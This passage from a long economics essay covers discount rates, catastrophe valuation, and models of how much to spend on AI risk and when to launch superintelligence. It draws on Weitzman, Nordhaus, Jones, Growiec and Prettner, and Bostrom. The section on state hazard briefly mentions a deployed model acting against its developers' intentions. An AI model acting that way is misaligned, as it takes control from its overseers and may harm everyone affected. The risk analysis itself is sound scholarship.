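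Another defence appeals to democracy. Stephen Marglin argued in 1963 that a democratic government should reflect the preferences of its present citizens, and officials who use a lower δ than voters would choose are overriding them. This argument has some force when the policy is a tax that voters must pay. It has less when the policy endangers outsiders, since a town can't consent to dumping waste in the river on behalf of the town downstream. People born later are outsiders in the same way. Voters may also want their government to be more patient than they are with their own money.

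Specialists still disagree about δ, though over a narrower range than the philosophical debate might suggest. In a survey of about 200 experts that Moritz Drupp and colleagues published in 2018, the most common answer was zero and the median was 0.5 percent. Freeman and Groom consider both values plausible for the UK. They kept 0.5 percent but noted that there is little good evidence about the public's preferences.

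### Why an uncertain rate falls over time

The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that an analyst who can't decide between a low discount rate and a high one should average the present values they produce rather than the rates themselves. The single rate that gives the same result as this average falls as the horizon lengthens.

If the true rate is equally likely to be 1 or 7 percent, the effective rate over t years is the R that satisfies

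1 ÷ (1 + R)^t = ½ × 1 ÷ 1.01^t + ½ × 1 ÷ 1.07^t

| Years ahead | Effective rate | Present value of a $1 trillion harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | $962 billion |
| 10 | 3.5% | $707 billion |
| 100 | 1.7% | $185 billion |
| 200 | 1.35% | $68 billion |

Discounted over a century, the harm is worth $370 billion today at 1 percent and only about $1 billion at 7 percent. The average of the two values is almost exactly half the first, because the second adds almost nothing. At a constant 4 percent, the midpoint of the two rates, the harm would be worth $20 billion.

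Christian Gollier found a puzzle in this reasoning. An analyst could ask what a dollar invested now will be worth later, instead of what a later harm is worth now. In a century, the dollar grows to $2.70 at 1 percent and $868 at 7 percent. The average is about $435, equivalent to a yearly rate of 6.3 percent, and this rate rises as the time horizon lengthens. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the conflict in 2010. People are richer in the future with the high return, so an extra dollar matters less to them. Once the calculation accounts for this, both methods give the same rate, which falls towards its lowest possible value as the horizon lengthens.

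The result depends on lasting uncertainty. If returns varied between 1 and 7 percent from year to year, they would average out over a century and the effective rate would hardly fall. Freeman and Groom tested this on British consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary fluctuations were too mild and short-lived to lower the rate much. Only the possibility of a lasting shift to lower growth produced much of a decline. They estimate that the rate for years about a century ahead should be 0.75 percentage points below today's, a more gradual decline than the one the UK had been using.

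### The date of a catastrophe and the length of the loss

A high discount rate does not by itself make extinction unimportant, even though most of the lives extinction would prevent lie far in the future. Extinction could happen soon, and its immediate harms would then be discounted much less than its later ones. People sometimes miss this because they confuse when a catastrophe happens with how long its effects last.

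If a disaster does all its harm at once and happens five years from now, discounting barely matters. The harm counts for 93 percent of its full size at 1.4 percent and 77 percent at 5.5 percent. Extinction is different because the loss continues every year afterwards. The present value of losing one year's welfare every year, starting next year, is

1 ÷ (1 + r) + 1 ÷ (1 + r)² + … = 1 ÷ r

If every future year would have been as good as the present one, losing them all counts today as a loss of 71 years of present welfare at a discount rate of 1.4 percent, and 18 years at 5.5 percent.

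| When the endless loss starts | Value at 1.4% | Value at 5.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Next year | 71 years | 18 years |
| Five years later | 67 years | 14 years |
| A hundred years later | 18 years | 1 month |

The choice between the two rates changes the answer about 200-fold for a danger a century away, but less than fivefold for one five years away. Even at 5.5 percent, lowering the chance of extinction five years from now by one percentage point would be worth about seven weeks of everyone's welfare, although what people would pay for that is a separate question. About 93 percent of the 18 years falls within the first 50 years after extinction, when many people alive today would otherwise still be living. Concern about near-term extinction therefore doesn't depend on caring about the distant future.

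These figures probably discount too much, because they apply all of r to welfare when the growth term is meant only for money. With pure time preference alone, the permanent loss equals 1,000 years of present welfare at Stern's rate of 0.1 percent and 67 years at Nordhaus's 1.5 percent. Even at Nordhaus's rate, extinction five years from now would be equivalent to losing about 62 years of present welfare. People who think AI could pose such a danger within a few years therefore don't need to show that δ should be low, but they do need to show that the danger is real.

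### Discounting for the chance of extinction

The one reason to discount later welfare that Sidgwick, Ramsey and Parfit could all accept is that nobody may be alive to enjoy it. If the annual risk of extinction is M, the probability that people will be alive in t years is (1 − M)^t. Multiplying later welfare by this probability has the same effect as a pure time preference of about M. Stern set δ, his rate of pure time preference, at 0.1 percent a year to allow for this risk, which implies an almost 10 percent chance that humanity will not survive the next century.

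Growiec and Prettner separate the risk of extinction from the ordinary risk of death. Suppose 1.5 percent of people die each year and the yearly chance of extinction is 0.1 percent. A purely selfish person should discount at about 1.6 percent, since both kinds of death end her enjoyment. A family that cares equally about all its members, and has enough children to replace those who die, should discount at only 0.1 percent, since births can't make up for extinction.

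They conclude that people who come to see extinction as more likely will become more impatient and less willing to invest in the long term, including in preventing extinction. They call this a paradox and suggest that it helps explain why societies spend so little on preventing pandemics or making AI safe. But they allow that if people believed a measure would lower the risk, they could approve it and become more patient again.

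That exception covers most of the cases that matter, because the purpose of such a measure is to lower the risk. The model only derives discount rates and doesn't include a choice about whether to pay for prevention, so the claim about weaker incentives needs a further calculation.

The philosopher David Thorstad made that calculation in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). It assumes that every year of survival is worth the same, that there is no other discounting, and that the yearly risk, M, stays constant. Humanity can then expect to last about 1 ÷ M years, which is 1,000 years at a risk of 0.1 percent and 100 years at 1 percent. Lowering this year's risk by 0.1 percentage points is therefore worth a year of welfare at the lower risk but only a tenth of a year at the higher one. Preventing one catastrophe is less valuable when background risk is high, because something else will probably end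 humanity soon afterwards.

Thorstad finds that removing all of this year's extinction risk, M, gains M × (1 ÷ M), or exactly one year of welfare, whether the risk was 0.1 percent or 10 percent. On these assumptions, pessimism about extinction undermines the claim, often made by pessimists, that preventing it has astronomical value.

However, the value of reducing a risk depends heavily on how long the reduction lasts and whether the danger is temporary. Permanently halving a constant risk of 1 percent a year raises humanity's expected future from 100 years to 200, a far larger gain than from halving it for only one year. Now suppose the risk is 1 percent a year for 50 years and then falls to 0.01 percent because people have learned to control the technology. Lowering this year's risk by 0.1 percentage points then adds about six years to humanity's expected future, some 60 times as much as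 when the risk stays at 1 percent forever.

Many people who worry about AI believe in a dangerous period of this kind. Thorstad replies that the danger would have to end soon and the later risk would have to be extremely low, and he finds the usual reasons for expecting this unconvincing. For example, settling other planets would not protect people from every danger that could spread between planets. His objection is fair against anyone who assumes a safe future without explaining how it will happen. But his low values also depend on assuming that the risk will stay high in the distant future whatever people do.

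Evidence that extinction is more likely than expected can strengthen or weaken the case for preventing a particular risk. If a technology turns out to carry a 10 percent risk instead of 1 percent, removing that risk becomes ten times as valuable, provided the other dangers stay the same. But removing just one risk is less valuable if many unrelated dangers turn out to be worse than expected, which is a reason to look for measures that reduce several risks at once.

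Analysts also should not count the risk of extinction twice. If they have multiplied a future benefit by the chance that humanity survives to enjoy it, they should not also raise the discount rate to account for that risk.

### The rates governments use

The United States has changed its official discount rates twice in a few years. In 2003, the White House told agencies to use both 3 and 7 percent in Circular A-4, its guide to assessing regulations. American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* explains that the 3 percent rate represented how the public trades present against later consumption, and the 7 percent rate represented the average pre-tax return on private capital. Agencies could also test a lower positive rate when a rule had important effects on later generations.

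A revised Circular in November 2023 replaced these with a default of 2 percent. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell notes that officials reached the new figure by applying almost the same method that gave 3 percent in 2003 to newer data. President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14192 revoked the revision, and *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the White House budget office rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version. In April, the office's director, Vought (2025), did the same for the companion guide to federal programmes, restoring a 1992 text in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*. The government's running account of the costs and savings from regulation uses 7 percent, according to OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*.

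The United Kingdom has moved the other way. Since 2003, the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for judging public spending and regulation, had used a discount rate of 3.5 percent, falling to 3 percent for effects more than 30 years away and 2.5 percent for those more than 75 years away. The Treasury announced a cut to 3 percent in September 2026, saying it wanted to give long-term projects "a fairer hearing", and confirmed it in the October budget. The University of York (2026) reports that ministers fully accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in Freeman and Groom's review, partly accepted five, and promised to review the rate every five years.

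The old UK rate combined a δ of 0.5 percent, an η of 1, growth of 2 percent and an extra 1 percent for "catastrophic risk". That extra 1 percent covered the risks of extinction, individual death and a project becoming obsolete, in unstated proportions. Freeman and Groom lower growth to 1.5 percent, raise η to 1.25 and subtract half a percentage point because severe recessions and other disasters might leave later people poorer. This gives 1.875 percent, which they round to 2 percent after comparing it with bond yields and practice abroad. They then keep an extra 1 percent, but use it to account for the risk that a typical project's benefits are smallest when people are poor and need them most.

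Some projects do the opposite. Pandemic preparations help little in most years but enormously in a disaster, so the review recommends a rate of only 1.5 percent for what it calls social insurance, falling to 0.75 percent after 75 years. Measures to prevent an AI catastrophe seem to fit the same description, although the review doesn't discuss them. The table applies each set of rates to the same trillion-dollar harm a century from now.

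| Guidance | Yearly rate | Present value |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2003 version, restored in 2025 | 7% | $1.2 billion |
| US, 2003 version, restored in 2025 | 3% | $52 billion |
| US, 2023 version, rescinded | 2%, if held constant | $138 billion |
| UK, before October 2026 | 3.5%, then 3%, then 2.5% | $51 billion |
| UK review, standard projects | 3%, then 2.5%, then 2.25% | $78 billion |
| UK review, social insurance | 1.5%, then 1%, then 0.75% | $339 billion |

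The choice between standard and social-insurance discount rates changes the result more than the entire recent UK reform does. The rate matters only if officials count the harm. Phillips-Robins observed in 2022 that no public assessment of a US regulation had included an attempt to estimate the value of preventing pandemics or of regulating AI that works against human interests.

Another proposal is to use a zero discount rate for irreversible effects, so that a permanent loss never shrinks to almost nothing. Taken literally, this has the same problem as treating ruin as infinitely bad, because even a permanent loss of $1 a year would outweigh any finite cost.

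A milder version sets only δ to zero and keeps the allowance for growth. UK guidance has asked for this as an additional test when a policy would cause large and practically irreversible transfers between generations. Freeman and Groom would drop the test and have officials publish the undiscounted effects year by year, so that ministers can debate fairness openly. For effects more than 125 years ahead, where a slight error in the rate can outweigh all other factors, they favour analysing welfare directly instead of using a standard rate. They also think extinction and lock-in are better handled by methods based on option value, although someone still has to decide how bad the permanent loss would be.

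## How much to give up to avoid a catastrophe

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, for example when they decide whether a safer road junction is worth building. They usually use the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from what people pay for smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, from the extra wages workers demand for dangerous jobs, or from surveys. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million, close to the figures US agencies use.

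At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. This is more than a year's output per person in the United States, about $85,000. But the spending would protect the rest of a person's life, and people could spread the cost over the years before the danger arrives. Over 20 years it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of output per person.

The price of $10 million per death avoided probably doesn't hold for very large risks. Most of the evidence concerns risks of around 1 in 10,000, and hardly anyone could pay $10 million to avoid certain death. The figure also reflects only what people would pay to reduce their own risk of dying, so it leaves out future generations.

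### What people alive today would gain

Some philosophers want to prevent extinction mainly because it would rule out an enormous number of future lives. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that this reasoning is unsuitable for a democracy because it would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would reject. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on prevention, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

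Shulman and Thornley start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century: 10 percent for an AI catastrophe, 3 percent for an engineered pandemic and 5 percent for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 17 percent a century, or 1.85 percent a decade if the risk is constant. Shulman and Thornley count only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, out of a world population of fewer than 9 billion. An average American therefore has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

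They then propose a programme of vaccine research, monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear risk reduction and AI safety research. It would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and they expect it to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. In a US population of 330 million, that would save about 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7 percent for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

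These are cautious values. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million, a 3 percent discount rate and a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley think more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. But if each year of healthy life is valued at $100,000, a standard closer to the one used for medical treatments, the programme only just passes, with a benefit of $412 billion.

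The 0.1-point reduction is a judgement and the least certain number. At $7 million a life, the programme would break even if it reduced the risk by about 0.06 points. Most of the money would go to pandemic defences, which Shulman and Thornley argue would pay for themselves just by making another pandemic like Covid-19 less likely. AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion, which would be worthwhile at the same value per life if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

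### Spending against AI risk

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, reaches far larger sums. He begins with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its output in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. Jones then derives a rule for the best level of spending:

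spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is $10 million, or about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With an effectiveness of 0.01, which Jones considers low, and a risk of 1 percent, the share to give up is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

In his full model, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. The model assumes a 1 percent chance of extinction at the end of the decade, and that spending could remove at most half of this risk. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Spending at the best level lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

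| Change to the assumptions | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money could remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A statistical life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

The full model's estimate is much higher than the first mainly because it uses an effectiveness of about 0.28 instead of 0.01. Nobody has measured this number for AI safety, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the other main assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, where the risk was low, spending was ineffective or both. The average depends on the ranges he chose, so it is better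 evidence that large spending could be justified than that 8 percent is the right amount.

*Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) compares these sums with government spending on asteroid defence. Chevalier roughly estimates that the United States spent at most $3 billion on a programme that lowered each American's ten-year risk of death by about 1.2 in 100,000. This implies a value of about $0.75 million a life, a tenth of what Jones assumes. Voters may care less about extinction than the sum of individual deaths suggests, or they may not grasp such small probabilities. Each country also has a reason to spend too little because most of the people its spending protects live elsewhere. These points do not refute Jones's calculation of what society should spend, but they make spending on that scale look politically unlikely.

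### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Jones, Shulman and Thornley all multiply a probability by a finite loss. For some catastrophes, the expected loss may not be finite. Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) showed how this can happen, in a result economists call the dismal theorem.

People have to estimate the chance of an extreme disaster from data that contain few or none. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, nobody knows exactly how wide the curve is, and allowing for this uncertainty raises the estimated probability of extreme outcomes. The resulting distribution has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of ever-worse outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. More data help, but there are never enough data on events outside the range of experience to make the tail thin.

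The second ingredient is a standard formula for the welfare that people get from consumption c:

U(c) = c^(1−θ) ÷ (1 − θ)

Here θ measures risk aversion and is the same as η in the Ramsey rule. If θ is above 1, utility falls towards minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. With θ = 3, every tenfold fall in consumption makes utility a hundred times more negative. The table shows utility multiplied by probability for three disasters, first with the probability falling tenfold from one disaster to the next, then with it falling a thousandfold.

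| Consumption left | Utility | Chance (tenfold fall) | Product | Chance (thousandfold fall) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −50 | 1% | −0.5 | 1% | −0.5 |
| 1% | −5,000 | 0.1% | −5 | 0.001% | −0.05 |
| 0.1% | −500,000 | 0.01% | −50 | 0.000001% | −0.005 |

In the first case, each worse disaster adds more to the expected loss than the one before, so the total is infinite. A society that relied on this calculation would give up almost everything to make the future a little safer. Discounting would not change this, because any fixed fraction of an infinite loss is still infinite.

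Weitzman kept the recommended spending finite by limiting the loss with a number like the value of a statistical life, but for the end of civilisation or of the natural world as people know it. The result depends heavily on that number and on how far into the tail of the probability distribution analysts look. For climate change, he thought these choices could matter more than the discount rate. He drew on 22 studies to suggest a 5 percent chance that temperatures would eventually rise by more than 10°C and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C, but called these estimates "wildly uncertain".

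### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus's first objection was to a utility function without a floor. Suppose an asteroid might destroy all consumption, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. With θ above 1, society should pay even if the chance of destruction is one in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, found this absurd because people accept tiny risks of death when avoiding them would be ruinously expensive.

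He also showed that a fat tail is not enough. If the probability density near zero consumption is proportional to c^k, the expected loss is finite whenever

k + 2 − θ > 0

Both cases in the table have fat tails, but the condition fails in the first, where k is 0, and holds in the second, where k is 2. Nordhaus examined records of past economic disasters and found that their tails did not seem fat enough to produce an infinite loss. He added that the theorem does not include policy. If no available measure could stop the worst asteroids, they would not affect which measure to choose.

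Nordhaus still accepted that rare disasters can dominate a decision. He illustrated a practical test with building rules near an earthquake fault. Planners could work out the best distance from the fault for the hundred-year earthquake, then for the thousand-year and ten-thousand-year ones. If the best distance soon stops growing, they can ignore still rarer earthquakes. If it keeps growing, they need to take those into account. Farber quotes Nordhaus as favouring something like an insurance premium against climate catastrophe, though Nordhaus admitted that its size is hard to set. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the technical details. By then the two disagreed more about how much extreme outcomes matter than about whether they do.

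The theorem is less relevant to human extinction than it seems. Extinction is a single outcome, so without a floor on utility, any chance of it makes the expected loss infinite, whatever the shape of the tail. With a floor, the expected loss is finite, and how much to give up depends on how likely and how bad extinction is.

### Several catastrophes at once

Even when losses are finite, a government can make the wrong decision by assessing each catastrophe separately, as the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck proved in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015). Their reasoning applies to measures expensive enough to change how rich society is.

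In a version of the model with θ = 2, suppose people would permanently give up half their consumption to avert either of two catastrophes, and averting each one costs 40 percent. Each measure passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but people would give up only two-thirds of their consumption to avert both. Once they have averted one, the future is already richer on average, and the other catastrophe threatens a smaller loss of welfare. They would then give up only a third of their remaining consumption to avert it, which is less than the 40 percent it costs, so they should avert only one of the two.

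This hardly affects Shulman and Thornley's programme, which would cost about 0.14 percent of US output a year, but it matters much more for Jones's 15.8 percent. If analysts made similar calculations for pandemics and nuclear war and added up the results, they would recommend spending nearly half of GDP.

### Risk in exchange for growth

AI may also bring great benefits, so people have to decide how much risk to accept for them as well as how much to pay to reduce it. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as

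g > δ × v

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, v is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra consumption matters less to them. In this example, they should stop when v reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, θ. With θ = 1, people should use the AI for 40 years and become 55 times as rich, at a 33 percent risk of extinction. With θ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, they should not start for either value of θ.

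Curvature matters so much because it can limit the welfare that wealth can provide. With θ = 2 and v at 6, the welfare from a year of life is 7 − 1/c, where c is 1 today. Welfare is therefore 6 now and could not exceed 7 even with infinite wealth. A gamble that offered infinite wealth at once would be worth taking only if the chance of extinction were below one in seven, or 14 percent. In Jones's fuller model, the maximum acceptable extinction risk is 7 percent, because incomes would grow by 2 percent a year without AI, giving people part of the gain anyway.

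### If AI also lengthens lives

The fuller model also includes a case in which AI cuts the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting.

| θ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
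| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When θ is 2 or 3, longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than infinite wealth does, because extra years do not lose their value the way extra consumption does. When Jones also lowers the discount rate in the infinite-wealth case, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent even with θ = 3.

These high limits depend on whose welfare is counted. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate means a larger population. If births fell enough to keep the population the same size, total welfare in his model would not rise, because each year would have the same number of people living equally well. People alive today would still gain, since they would rather live to 200 than be replaced by someone else. Bostrom takes this argument for accepting risk much further. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone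 dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. He acknowledges that many people would consider the risk of extinction worse, and their view would lower the limits.

### The 0.28 percent limit

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, arrive at a much stricter limit. They compare ordinary growth of 1.75 percent a year with a world in which AI takes over the main decisions and growth rises to 30 percent. With θ = 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent, a planner who cares about everyone's welfare should build such an AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent. If extinction were certain but delayed, it would have to be at least 196 years away. (One sentence in the paper gives the limit as 0.0028 percent, but this is a slip.)

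The 0.28 percent depends on how Growiec and Prettner scale consumption. They measure it in multiples of the subsistence level, below which people die, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. For an average American, who consumes about $56,000 a year, subsistence would then cost little more than a dollar a year. With θ = 1.5, the 47,000 multiple makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with the 6 that Jones derives from the value of a statistical life. The table gives their limits and the limits their model would produce with Jones's value.

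| θ | Growiec and Prettner's limit | Limit if a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

Higher risk aversion still makes people much more careful, but they no longer demand near-perfect safety. If utility has no ceiling, as with θ = 0.7, the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction at the same growth and discount rates. Jones finds such conclusions unappealing, and they are one reason economists usually prefer a θ above 1.

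### When safety spending buys little

Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to remove the danger altogether. The planner would give up at least 10 percent every year, even to avoid a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction followed by a 1 percent chance of extinction 50 years later. They use θ = 1 here instead of 1.5, because with higher values the planner would either refuse to build the AI or give up almost everything.

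For the immediate risk alone, the share w that people would give up follows from

−ln(1 − w) = p × (ln C + g ÷ r)

where p is the risk, C is today's consumption in multiples of subsistence, g is growth and r is the discount rate. At 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, the right-hand side is 0.01 × (10.8 + 10), so w is about 19 percent. This result is much less sensitive to the subsistence level. If a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, the share is still about 15 percent.

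However, it is the share of consumption that people would pay forever for complete safety, in an economy growing by 30 percent a year. Growiec and Prettner conclude that today's spending on AI safety is far too low. That may well be true, but willingness to pay alone doesn't establish it, because no one can buy complete safety. The right budget also depends on how much risk each extra dollar removes. In Jones's spending model, the best budget drops from 15.8 percent of GDP to zero if safety work is only a fifth as effective as he assumes.

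Jones's spending model assumes that companies will build the AI and covers only how much to spend on making it safer, so a budget of zero would not mean that the AI is safe enough to build. If money can't lower the risk, the limits in *The A.I. Dilemma* apply instead. With θ = 2, growth of 10 percent and no gain in life expectancy, a risk of more than about 5 percent would be a reason not to build the AI.

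## How long to delay advanced AI

A government that sets a limit on acceptable risk also has to decide how long to wait before building an AI, because researchers may be able to lower a risk that is too high this year. But while it waits, people keep dying of diseases that AI might have cured, and other dangers continue. The best delay depends mostly on whose lives count and on how quickly safety research reduces the risk.

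### State hazard and step hazard

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished two kinds of danger that respond differently to delay. State hazard grows with the time spent at a given level of capability. A model in use could act against its developers' intentions on any day, so two years of use are about twice as dangerous as one. Step hazard comes with each advance to a higher level, because nobody knows exactly how a stronger model will behave until someone has trained it. Step hazard depends on how far developers advance, regardless of how long they take.

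Spreading the same advance over more months adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. Suppose reaching the next level carries a total step hazard of 0.2, and the state hazard on the way is 0.01 a month. If the advance takes a year, the cumulative hazard is 0.32 and the probability of catastrophe is 27 percent. If it takes two years, the cumulative hazard is 0.44 and the probability is 36 percent. The slower path is safer only if people use the extra year to reduce the danger. If safety research halved both hazards on the two-year path, the probability would fall to 20 percent.

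Pausing AI development stops the step hazard, which is the risk from developing more advanced models. The state hazard, which is the risk from running existing models, continues during the pause, and the step hazard returns when development resumes.

### A rule for when to stop waiting

Damon Binder worked out a simple timing rule in 2021. Suppose that a successful launch of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, would end all other threats to humanity, and that a failed launch would end humanity. If p is the risk of failure and m is the yearly background hazard from everything else, the chance of a good outcome after waiting t years is

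e^(−mt) × (1 − p)

Waiting raises this chance as long as

yearly fall in p ÷ (1 − p) > m

People should delay launching advanced AI as long as waiting another year would raise the chance of success by a larger percentage than the annual background hazard. If the risk of failure is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year raises the chance of success from 80 to 82 percent, a proportional gain of 2.5 percent. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, they should wait until the risk has fallen to about 1 percent, but with a hazard of 1 percent a year, they should launch when the risk reaches about 9 percent. A government that counts threats to its own survival as part of the hazard may therefore accept a much larger gamble than would be best for humanity.

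The rule also implies that people should launch eventually, however dangerous the AI is, because a constant background hazard would otherwise destroy them in the end. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) similarly argues that a delay of centuries would not reduce total risk, because safety research would bring diminishing gains while somebody might develop another dangerous technology, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. It argues that another year of delay might reduce total risk, however, since AI is probably the most dangerous single step.

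### Bostrom's case for an early launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only people alive now. The background danger they face includes ordinary death, and 170,000 people die each day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal.

People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate, people could expect to live another 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching at once gives people more expected years than never launching when

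(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 percent, but that limit depends heavily on how many years of life superintelligence is assumed to add. If it added only 20 years to the average remaining life, the limit would be 33 percent.

But the alternative to launching now may be launching later, when the AI is safer. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk falls by a constant percentage each year. The best moment to launch is when it reaches

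(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + s + δ)

Here m₀ is the current death rate of 1 in 40 a year, m₁ is the later rate of 1 in 1,400, s is the continuous rate at which safety work lowers the risk, and δ is pure time preference. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year and δ is zero, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches about 19 percent. The table gives the best delay under this formula for different starting risks.

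| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now | 50% risk now, discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years | 29 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 11 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 15 months | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |

Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. When progress is very fast, researchers soon remove most of the risk. When it is very slow, waiting hardly lowers the risk while people go on dying. Progress of around 10 percent a year justifies longer delays because the work takes time and waiting keeps lowering the risk. Even then, about a fifth of the people alive today would die during a nine-year wait.

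Discounting makes people more cautious here, although it usually makes them care less about future harm. Most of the 1,400 years of life expected after success lie far in the future, so discounting shrinks the reward for success much more than the loss from dying soon. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, 1,400 years of expected life are worth 33 years today, and 40 years are worth 18. The highest risk worth accepting in a choice between launching now and never launching then falls from 97 to 44 percent. Bostrom notes that the effect reverses if life after success would be much better than life now, because impatient people would want that better life sooner.

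### A pause just before launch

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once developers have a system capable of superintelligence but have not yet deployed it widely, because researchers can then test the system itself, rather than only its weaker predecessors, and use it to help with the research. He expects rapid progress for weeks or months, then slower progress as researchers solve the easiest problems. In this version of the model, the best policy is often to reach this stage quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years.

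He also considers a pause whose length depends on test results. Developers begin without knowing whether the system's risk is 1 percent, 99 percent or one of five values in between. They run another test each time their work has cut the risk by a fifth, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but rarely distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. They still help because developers can launch sooner after good results and wait longer after bad ones.

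A late pause is useful only if somebody is able and willing to impose it. Bostrom thinks the most attractive kind is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead, since the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months at most. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might think it pointless and refuse a later one. A pause with an exemption for national security could push the work into secret military projects, and one that never ended could permanently lose the benefits of AI. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* takes these trade-offs seriously but argues that society should still try hard to put itself in a position to restrain AI when safety requires it.

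### Why the acceptable risk ranges from 0.28 to 97 percent

Growiec and Prettner found that a planner should accept a risk of at most 0.28 percent, while Bostrom's simplest calculation allows almost 97 percent. The two calculations assume different gains from success. Growiec and Prettner assume that people become much richer but don't live longer, whereas Bostrom assumes that they live 35 times as long.

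The two calculations also count different people. Growiec and Prettner's planner acts for humankind, which continues after everyone now alive has died. Longer lives therefore add nothing to total welfare if the population stays the same size, and no risk of extinction is worth taking for them alone. If success also made life twice as good, the highest acceptable risk would be 50 percent. If only existing people counted and the discount rate were 3 percent, it would be 44 percent with no improvement in the quality of life and 72 percent with life twice as good.

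The remaining difference is how much value each analysis gives to extra benefits. Growiec and Prettner assume a level of risk aversion that caps the welfare wealth can provide, although their limit would be 16 percent with Jones's value for a year of life. Bostrom's simplest calculation gives the thousandth year of life the same value as the coming one. When he allows for declining value, he assumes a mild decline taken from health economics, which would lower the 97 percent limit only to about 93 percent.

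### Objections to counting only people alive now

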